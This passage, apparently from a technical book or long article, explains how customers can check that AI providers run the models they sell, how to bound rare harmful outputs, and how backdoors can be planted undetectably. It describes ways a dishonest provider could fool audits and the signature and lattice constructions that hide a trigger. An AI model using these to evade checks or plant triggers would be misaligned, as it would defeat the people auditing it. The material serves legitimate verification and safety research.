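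This stronger guarantee depends on more assumptions. The proof requires the miners who add blocks to the blockchain to behave honestly, although Yeoh and colleagues write that the method needs no trust assumption. Nobody has proved that the score is hard to fake, and the analysis covers only a restricted class of attackers. The paper reports no new experiment and relies on earlier demonstrations of the quantum test.

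Verification also takes a lot of computation, because the verifier has to simulate some of the circuits on ordinary hardware. Yeoh and colleagues suggest that the time needed could fall below one hour on a graphics processor if the provider used enough quantum computers in parallel. That delay might be acceptable for a monthly lottery, but not for every hand in an online card game.

### What an honest draw does not prove

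The proof in Biswas and Cormode's protocol remains valid even if people give false answers, because the protocol checks that each answer is 0 or 1 but not that it is true. It also remains valid if the holder influences the count by choosing whom to ask, since the protocol covers only people who have submitted a commitment. And it remains valid if a holder who knows the noise tells it to a friend, who can then work out the exact count while everyone else sees the noisy one.

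The decision rule may also be bad, even if the draw was honest. An inspector can prove that it visited with a probability of 5% when deterring violations takes 34%. Cryptography can be used to prove some properties of a rule, even a secret one. In *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023), a seller commits to a hidden pricing rule and proves that it followed the rule. The seller can also prove that the rule has a particular property, for example that buyers can't gain by lying about how much they would pay. But someone has to choose the property and define it precisely. A school could prove that it drew places honestly under a rule that gave some families 50 tickets each, but the proof would not show whether those families deserved them.

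## Checking that an AI provider runs the model it sells

Customers of a language model usually get no proof that the provider ran the model they paid for. They send a request, pay for each token (a word or part of a word) and receive text. Several companies may sell access to the same open-weight model, which is one whose weights (the numbers produced by training) anyone can download. A provider can secretly cut its costs by running a smaller model or by quantizing the one it advertises, which means storing each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16.

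Providers also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a fault in its service had prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors, but the fault went undetected for weeks. In the other case, Moonshot AI compared how different providers' versions of its Kimi K2 model called software tools. On this coarse measure, some were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version. Neither case shows that anyone cheated, and Anthropic itself would have benefited from a better check.

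### Why honest reruns differ

Running the same request on a trusted copy of the model and comparing the answers is not a reliable check, because the answers can differ even when the provider is honest. This is partly because the answers are generated with some randomness. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The server turns the scores into probabilities, draws a token and repeats the process. At temperature zero, the least random setting, the server always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

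Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but reruns can still differ because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then loses the second 0.4 the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models split long sums into parts and add the parts in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server handles together. A customer can get a different answer because the server was busier.

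A rounding error changes which token a model picks only when two tokens have nearly equal scores, but one changed token can change everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests on a small Llama model, first one at a time and then in batches of varying size. The two answers to a request typically began with hundreds of identical tokens. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately, because the model was continuing two different texts.

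Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers. The differences are larger between companies. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several providers of two small models and compared the greedy answers with those from their own copies of the models. No answer matched exactly, so a verifier who required identical text would have accused every provider.

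### Comparing distributions of answers

If single answers can't be compared, a verifier can collect many and test whether they come from the advertised model's distribution. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed such a test using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The verifier sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If the provider is honest, its answers should match the trusted answers about as often as the trusted answers match each other. To estimate how large a gap between these match rates chance could produce, the verifier repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and measures the gap again.

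A provider can weaken such a test by partial substitution, in which it uses the cheaper model for only a share ρ of requests. Suppose some measurement averages μ for the real model and μ′ for the substitute. The provider's answers then average

(1 − ρ)μ + ρμ′ = μ + ρ(μ′ − μ)

If a provider substitutes another model on a fraction ρ of requests, the signal is ρ times as strong as under full substitution. The number of answers needed to detect it therefore grows as 1/ρ², as it did for small biases in matching pennies. If 100 answers are enough to detect full substitution, the verifier needs 2,500 when the provider substitutes on 20% of requests and 40,000 when it substitutes on 5%.

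Cai and colleagues ran the MMD test on a mix of answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and its 8-bit version. When the 8-bit version supplied 20% of the answers, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. With smaller models, it rarely detected the 8-bit version even when that version supplied all the answers. An 8-bit copy is about the hardest substitute to detect, so the test might still detect an unrelated model that supplied a fifth of the answers.

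Other simple checks failed to detect quantization. Cai and colleagues trained four classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantized version, but their accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is reveals at most its family and developer, and a hidden instruction can change the answer. Quantization hardly changed the larger models' scores on standard tests. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

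An undetectable change to the model probably does little harm to many customers, although they may be paying for something they don't get. But quantizing an 8-billion-parameter Llama to 8 bits lowered its score on a set of maths problems from 20.4% to 15.2%. Researchers who publish results about a named model also need to know that they tested that model.

### Ranking one answer against a hundred

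The MMD test needs several answers to each prompt, and a provider could notice the repeated requests and send them to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that sends each prompt only once and can use ordinary users' questions.

For every prompt, the verifier gets one answer from the provider and 100 from a trusted copy of the model. It scores each answer by how high its tokens tend to rank among the trusted model's predictions for the next token, then ranks the provider's answer against the other 100 by score. If the provider is honest, its answer is equally likely to take any place, so the places should be spread evenly over many prompts. A provider whose answers land too often near the top or bottom is probably running something other than the model it sells.

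Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests, using 100 requests to the provider for each. The table shows the probability of detection averaged over substitution shares from 0% to 100%. A test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
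| Llama 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank test did clearly better on one 4-bit model and slightly better on the other two. Neither test was much use on 8-bit versions. Zhu and colleagues didn't try the rank test against a provider who knew about the test and sent the most revealing prompts to the real model.

When Zhu and colleagues tested commercial services, the rank test flagged two providers of the Llama model in 96% and 99% of trials. This shows only that the providers' answers differed from those of the trusted copy, which might be due to a cheaper model or just different settings. In one case, the MMD test flagged a provider every time because its answers lacked a space at the beginning. When the researchers put the space back, the rate fell to 21%.

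### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers set their own temperatures, add their own standing instructions and sometimes penalise repeated words, often without documenting any of this. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a provider's answers could have come from any of 16 to 19 honest configurations. The paper, from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, appeared in October 2026.

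The method relies on a difference between settings and substitution. A change of temperature or instructions shifts all the answers a little, while partial substitution leaves most of them alone and adds a few that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. The audit has three steps:

1. The verifier runs the claimed model over each answer and measures how surprising the tokens are, where the surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. It subtracts the surprise the model would expect from its own writing and divides by the standard deviation. An answer that the claimed model wrote should score near zero, and a score above 3 is rare.
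2. It finds the one temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This removes most of the shift that an honest provider's settings cause.
3. It counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if the count is higher than a fixed threshold. The threshold is high enough that each honest configuration causes a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

Counting outliers can also reduce the number of requests needed to detect partial substitution. If honest answers almost never scored above 3 and substituted ones always did, the verifier would need only enough requests to receive one substituted answer. If 20% of answers were substituted, 14 requests would include at least one with a probability of 96%. The number of requests needed would grow as 1/ρ rather than 1/ρ², where ρ is the share of answers substituted.

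Scores for honest answers don't follow a bell curve exactly. If they did, about 0.3 of 200 honest answers would exceed 3, but in one test with short answers, Mei and colleagues had to allow seven such outliers to cover every honest configuration. An alarm therefore required at least eight. A provider that substitutes another model on 5% of requests would supply only about ten substituted answers in 200, so the allowance that prevents false alarms can also let substitution go undetected.

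Mei and colleagues audited 26 real services for two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. To measure detection, they mixed answers from real substitutes with answers from the claimed model. The table shows the detection rates for Qwen3.8-27B with answers of up to 400 tokens.

| Substitute | 5% of 200 requests | 10% of 200 | 25% of 200 | 10% of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
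| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, independent provider | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

The audit easily catches models from another family, while the previous version of the same model is the hardest to catch. The last two rows show the same substitute on two services, presumably with different settings. The audit nearly always misses it on the service in the last row, and sending more requests doesn't help. A dishonest provider that could choose its substitute and settings freely would look for a combination like that.

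In the main comparison, with the same allowance for honest differences, the rank test and the MMD test never detected 10% substitution with 200 requests. The comparison somewhat favours API-TAIL, because Mei and colleagues adapted these older tests from a different task, in which the verifier knows the provider's settings. It still shows how much the older tests depend on that knowledge.

The auditor partly decides what counts as honest. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of their list of honest setups, the Qwen developer's own service failed 27% of audits on short answers. With the penalties included, it failed 3.5%. The list also includes some 8-bit and 4-bit versions, so the audit can't be expected to catch a provider that quantizes the model. Another provider failed 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones because it adds its own instructions, which its documentation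 discloses.

### Sharing the seed

All of these tests let the provider choose at random, so they accept many different answers. Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, removes most of that freedom by having the provider and the verifier use the same seed.

Many servers draw tokens by the Gumbel-Max method. The server generates a random number gᵢ for every possible token i, from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest value of

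zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the token's logit and T is the temperature. This gives each token exactly the probability it should have. Once the seed is fixed, so are all the random numbers, and the choice depends only on the logits. An honest provider and the verifier can disagree only because of rounding.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and three tokens are possible.

| Token | Logit | Random number | Total |
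|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.00 | 0.38 | 2.38 |
| dog | 1.50 | 0.90 | 2.40 |
| bird | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The verifier expects "dog". If the provider returned "cat", the gap is 0.02, which rounding could easily cause. If it returned "bird", the gap is 1.60, which rounding almost never causes. Without the seed, all three tokens would have been plausible.

The verifier feeds the provider's finished answer into its trusted copy of the model and calculates the gap at every token. Because it doesn't generate its own answer, an early difference can't distort the rest of the comparison. Processing finished text is also three to five times faster, in tokens per second, than generating it.

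With a Llama model on identical hardware, the gap exceeded 0.12 for one in 1,000 tokens from an honest provider. When the provider used a 4-bit version, the gap exceeded about 1 for one in 100 tokens. The 4-bit version also produced more tokens that the agreed settings would have excluded as too unlikely, 0.9% compared with 0.04%.

Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens match when the provider is honest, though their detailed results show 95% to 97% for some honest set-ups of one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The 4-bit versions still matched on 92% to 93% of tokens, and even a provider using the wrong seed matched on 76% to 85%, because many tokens are so likely that the random numbers make no difference. A single token is therefore weak evidence, so the verifier has to average the gaps over many tokens.

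### How many tokens the verifier needs

The usual measure of a detector's accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. A verifier who checks many honest providers also needs to know how well the detector works when false alarms are rare. The next table gives both figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models Karvonen and colleagues tested. With the "8-bit cache", a less drastic change, the provider saves memory by storing the model's intermediate results from earlier tokens less precisely.

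| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights, under 1% false alarms | 8-bit cache | 8-bit cache, under 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A few hundred tokens, or about one page of text, are enough to detect 4-bit weights. For subtler changes, such as the 8-bit cache, Karvonen and colleagues estimate 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The results in the strict columns suggest that a verifier who must avoid false alarms should plan for the upper end of that range or more with this model.

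Partial substitution is less of a problem here than in the earlier tests because the verifier can judge each long answer separately when checking for 4-bit weights. For these, 300 tokens are nearly enough for a verdict, and an answer from the substitute looks equally suspicious however often the provider substitutes. If the verifier instead averaged the gaps over all requests, substitution on 20% of them would again multiply the number of tokens needed by about 25. The share of requests substituted still matters for subtler changes, because one answer doesn't contain enough evidence to detect them.

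The shared seed also helps catch a provider that tries to hide a 4-bit model by lowering the temperature. A 4-bit model's tokens are slightly more surprising on average than they should be, so a test that looks only at average surprise can detect it. Karvonen and colleagues found that when the temperature was lowered to correct the average, to 0.89 in one experiment, such a test did little better than guessing. Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit model, because correcting the average doesn't produce the right token at each position.

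Once the seed is fixed, a provider can choose a token only where the candidates are so close that rounding could decide between them. If that is true of about 1% of tokens, a dishonest provider could choose between two or three tokens at about five places in a 500-token answer. That might be enough to hide a few bits of information but not to substitute a different model.

### When honest hardware varies

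The verifier must decide which differences count as rounding error, and more variety among honest providers makes faults harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest results for Qwen3-30B-A3B from two types of GPU and different ways of dividing the work among GPUs. With false alarms kept below 1%, the standard version of Token-DiFR couldn't detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens. When the provider and the verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

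They also left one honest set-up out of the pool. It ran the same model with different software, and its gaps were about as large as those from an 8-bit cache, so including it would have meant accepting the 8-bit cache as honest too. With that set-up left out, a provider who uses that software in good faith could fail the check.

How the verifier combines the gaps also affects which faults it can detect. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the model's scores and picked one of the top two at random. A test based on the average gap didn't detect this fault in the pooled results for Qwen3-30B-A3B. A version that counted only the very largest gaps detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A verifier can run several such tests on the same data with almost no extra computation, although each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

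A November 2025 test covered five public providers of a small Llama model at temperature zero, where no seed is needed. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older format for conversations, which probably explains much of their difference. Even with about 500,000 tokens from each provider, the test could show how far a service was from the reference but not why.

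### Checking the model's internal numbers

A model calculates thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each token. These reveal more than the token does, because a 4-bit model that picks the right token still calculates slightly different activations. In Activation-DiFR, the second method of Karvonen and colleagues, the provider sends a short fingerprint of the activations along with its answer. To make the fingerprint, the provider multiplies the activations by a random matrix that both sides know, which reduces more than 4,000 numbers to perhaps eight. Such random projections roughly preserve distances, so the verifier can calculate its own fingerprint and use the distance between the two to estimate how much the activations differ.

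Fingerprints of two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. The fingerprints needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC, an earlier method, and took up less than half a byte per token when the provider and verifier used the same hardware. The provider has to change its software to send them, but doesn't need to share a sampling seed with the verifier.

Matching activations don't prove that the claimed model wrote the text. A provider could have a cheaper model write the answer, or write it by hand, then run the claimed model over the finished text and send those activations, and the fingerprints would match. In the tests, Activation-DiFR was no better than guessing at detecting a wrong seed when false alarms were kept below 1%.

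Karvonen and colleagues argue that this trick wouldn't save money because the provider would still have to run the full model, but by their own figures it could. If processing a finished text is three to five times as fast as writing one, getting the genuine activations costs only 20% to 33% as much as an honest answer. A provider whose cheap model costs a tenth as much to run as the real one would then save more than half, although it would still need enough memory for the full model. Combining the fingerprints with Token-DiFR prevents this, because the cheap model's text would also have to contain the tokens that the seed requires.

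### Making every rerun identical

If honest reruns always produced the same tokens, the verifier could treat the provider as a deterministic agent, and a single wrong token would reveal cheating. A 4-bit model that differs on 7% of tokens would have a 95% chance of producing a wrong token within the first 42.

Thinking Machines Lab showed that a model can give reproducible answers on fixed hardware if the GPU adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Popular server programs now offer this as an option, but the fixed order prevents some of the usual ways of sharing work across the processor. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens per second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second.

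Their own system, LLM-42, generates a few dozen tokens with the usual fast method, then recalculates them in a group of fixed size. Most GPU programs add numbers in the same order whenever the input has the same size, so the recalculation always gives the same result. If the two sets of tokens match, the server releases them; otherwise it goes back to the last token that matched and continues from there. For more than half of requests, the server never has to go back, and it skips the recalculation for requests that don't need reproducible answers.

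The recalculation in LLM-42 happens on the provider's own server and proves nothing to a customer. It helps a verifier because a rerun should give the same answer, but only if the verifier has the same kind of GPU, the same software and the same settings. A verifier who compares providers with different hardware still needs a statistical test.

### Proofs and trusted chips

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a rerun and could keep the weights secret, but generating one takes a long time. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system, zkTorch, that needed about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. An earlier system, zkLLM, took about 13 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 16 minutes to generate commitments.

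By one estimate, proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take about 18 days, plus another 23 days for the commitments. This assumes a separate pass for every token. Token-DiFR checks a finished answer in one pass, and if a proof could do the same, the 18 days might fall to about 13 minutes. That is still a long wait for an answer that the model writes in seconds, but it might be acceptable for a few disputed answers.

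Special hardware is much faster. Some recent GPUs have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the provider's other software can't alter. The chip can certify which program and weights are running there. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way with 64 requests at once, it produced 3% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to return the first token. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, somebody has to confirm that the certified program is the right one, and providers have to offer the service.

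### Weights, seeds and unchecked requests

Every statistical method here except the simplest needs a trusted copy of the model. Customers can therefore check open-weight models but can't use Token-DiFR on a model whose weights the company keeps secret. The company can use Token-DiFR on its own servers, where it might have caught a fault like the one Anthropic disclosed. An outside auditor would need access to the weights or have to rely on trusted chips or proofs.

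Token-DiFR also needs the provider to accept a seed for each request and disclose how it generates random numbers from that seed. vLLM, a widely used open-source server program, already does both. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested the method with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by letting a smaller one draft the text, and each variant of that technique may need its own check. The provider has to know the seed because it makes the draws, whereas in the tank example the watermark had to stay secret from the attacker. The verifier should choose the seed so that the provider can't try many and keep the best.

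The provider must not be able to tell which requests the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could run the real model at temperature zero, where checks are easiest, and a cheaper one at every other setting. It could also recognise questions from well-known tests and use the real model for those. If only auditors sent seeds, the provider could identify their requests by the seed. The safest arrangement is for every request to carry a seed and for the verifier to choose finished answers at random to check.

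Random checks work well against a provider that cheats often, but catching rare cheating takes many more checks. If a provider substitutes another model on one request in 1,000, the verifier has to check about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of including at least one substituted answer. With a false alarm rate of 1% per answer, those checks would also flag about 30 honest answers.

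## Testing for rare failures and hidden triggers

Even if a provider runs exactly the model it advertises, that model may fail in ways nobody has seen. Suppose a developer gives a language model 10,000 test requests and finds no harmful replies. The model may never fail, or it may fail too rarely for the tests to reveal it.

### What a clean record proves

If the model fails on a share p of requests and the tests are independent, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which the model would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

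(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 10,000 clean tests the bound is 0.03%, so up to 300,000 failures per billion uses are consistent with the evidence. Reducing the bound to one failure per billion would take 3 billion clean tests.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a 1934 method that gives both a lower and an upper bound on the failure rate. It splits the 5% chance of error equally between the two bounds, which raises the upper bound after n tests without a failure to about 3.7/n.

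The rule's bound depends on how the developer tested. If the 10,000 tests were 100 prompts repeated 100 times each, and each prompt either always or never causes a failure, they count as only 100 tests and the bound is 3%. If the program that checks the replies misses half of the harmful ones, the bound doubles. The tests also have to resemble real use, because no formula can correct for a mismatch.

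### Forecasting from near misses

A test usually records only whether a reply was harmful, so two requests can both pass even if one had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful reply and the other 1 in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, call this chance the elicitation probability and use it to forecast failures that no test has yet produced.

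They look at the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities and extrapolate from them. If p(n) is the elicitation probability of the worst query among n, the forecast assumes that

−log p(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants fitted to those ten queries. For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of causing a failure and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts that it will fall by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

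Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries.

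Some forecasts were much further off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

To save computation, most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, although a model could give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and they were right three times out of four about whether its elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

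Risk can also add up across many queries when no single query is very risky. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. The method can forecast this combined risk as well.

The forecasts come with no guarantee, and the largest deployment in the experiments was only 1,000 times the size of the evaluation set for individual queries. The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. People trying to misuse a model will change their approach when it refuses, and adaptive attacks on agents succeeded far more often than first attempts.

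### Sampling from a less safe version

Measuring a small elicitation probability by brute force takes thousands of replies to the same query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first did this for five small open models. They used 313 harmful queries with no tricks to get around the models' safety training, and had another model judge the replies.

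| Percentage of queries with a harmful reply | One greedy reply | At least one of 10,000 random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

With so many replies, even rare errors by the judge can affect the results. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, those errors alone would put 63% of queries in the last column. Olmo's figure is 17.9%, so this judge probably had a lower error rate, at least on Olmo's replies.

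Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to get similar estimates from far fewer replies. They made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its activations in the direction that separates harmful replies from safe ones. They sampled replies from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful reply x by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) and q(x) are its probabilities under the original and unsafe versions. The average weight over all replies, with safe ones counting as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate.

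Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Among 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 0.0001. With 500 replies from the original model, the developer would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

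The estimate is right on average if the unsafe version can produce every reply the original can. But if the two models tend to fail in different ways, most runs will miss the original model's typical failures and give too low an estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing in some of the original model's predictions and by letting the original model finish replies that the unsafe version has started.

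The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. However, the comparison left out queries for which brute force had found no harmful reply, so it provides little evidence about how well the method works on the rarest failures. The method also needs the model's weights and estimates the risk of only one query at a time.

The risk of a harmful reply can change greatly with a query's wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each query 25 times. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. A developer who tested only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk, even with an exact estimate for that wording.

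Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the reworded queries to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. They split the queries at random, so rewordings of the same question would usually have been in both groups. Predicting the risk of new questions is probably harder.

### A guaranteed lower bound

Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful replies to find a guaranteed lower bound on a model's failure rate on a given prompt. The probability that a model writes a particular reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which a computer can calculate exactly. If the search finds two harmful replies with probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001, the failure rate is at least 0.0003, even if the search missed others. The search uses the model's activations to decide which unfinished replies to extend. If it chooses poorly, the bound may be too low to be useful, but it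 is still correct.

A lower bound on a model's failure rate can show that the model is unsafe but never that it is safe. In one test, a search with a budget of 1,000 tokens proved that a small Llama model fails on a question about making explosives at least 6 times in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no failures and gave an upper bound of 4.9%, so the true rate could lie anywhere between two bounds that differ by a factor of about 80,000.

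An upper bound of 4.9% corresponds to only about 73 replies by the Clopper–Pearson formula, so it isn't surprising that sampling found nothing. The guarantee also depends on the definition of harm. In this test, a reply counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so a refusal that mentioned one of them would have counted as harmful too.

### When only the replies are visible

Outsiders who want to test a commercial model usually can't see its weights or token probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only the model's replies. It reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones.

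They used it to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write at least 20,000 tokens in reply to a short random prompt. The longest tenth of the first 1,000 replies had at least 878 tokens. RareTrap varied the prompts behind those replies to get 1,000 more that also passed 878 tokens, and the longest tenth of these had at least 1,719. The next round reached 8,118 tokens, and in the last, 33.5% of the replies reached 20,000. The estimated probability is

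0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This took 3,700 requests. The same number of independent requests would have produced about one such reply on average. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3% after 1,900 requests. At that rate, 1,900 independent requests would have produced about 25 such replies, so the method gained little for that model.

The prompts are strings of about 40 tokens that a random procedure picks with the help of a second model, so they don't resemble ordinary questions. Changing the second model changed the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. One Nemotron model wrote over-long replies to 54.5% of prompts from one source and 0.9% from another. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn that their figures are not failure rates in real use. They checked the method against direct sampling in four cases and found good agreement. They did not check it for much rarer events.

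Estimates of rare events can be too low or too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods on very small models, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that search for inputs that cause the event often found none and returned an estimate of zero, which a developer could mistake for good news. A method based on activations tended to overestimate the probability. It did worse than the paper's own method when errors in both directions counted about equally, but could do better when underestimates counted much more. The best choice therefore depends on whether a missed failure or a false alarm would be worse.

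| Method | What it needs | What it gives | Guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Clean tests that resemble real use | Upper bound on the failure rate | Yes, with 95% confidence |
| Jones and colleagues | Elicitation probabilities for a sample of queries | Forecast for many more queries | No |
| Angell and colleagues | Model weights and a judge | Failure rate for one query | No |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Model weights and a definition of harm | Lower bound for one prompt | Yes |
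| Eshra and colleagues | Replies only | Failure rate for artificial prompts | No |

Only the rule of three guarantees that failures are rare, and it is also the method that needs the most tests.

### A trigger that testing cannot find

An attacker can deliberately cause rare failures by planting a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The company could plant a backdoor and then sell applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

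Their first construction uses a digital signature. The owner of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone can check it with a matching public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The backdoor works as follows:

1. The company treats part of each application, such as the last digits of its numbers, as a possible signature on the rest.
2. It adds a signature check with the public key to the model.
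3. If the signature is invalid, the original model decides as usual. If it is valid, the backdoor approves the loan.
4. For a paying customer, the company signs the application with the secret key and writes the signature into those digits.

The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. If a random application had a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of containing a valid signature, a billion tests a second for ten billion years would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding one. The rule of three still holds for ordinary applications, because they almost never contain the trigger, but it doesn't cover applications from customers who have bought a signature.

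This construction works for any classifier. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most cryptography depends on them. An inspector who examines the model itself may notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide, but still can't find an input that passes it. Seeing other customers' signed applications doesn't help either, because each signature is valid for only one message.

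### Hiding a trigger in random weights

A second construction in the 2022 paper withstands inspection of the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network based on random Fourier features, which classifies an input x by the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m))

The training algorithm draws the vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector k and draws the gᵢ so that each product gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus ½. Adding k to any input then moves every angle by about half a turn, which flips the sign of every cosine and therefore the classification.

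The tampered vectors look like genuine random draws to an inspector. Telling the two apart would require solving certain lattice problems, which researchers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common building block that replaces negative values with zero. It relies on the assumption that a sparse pattern hidden in random data is hard to find.

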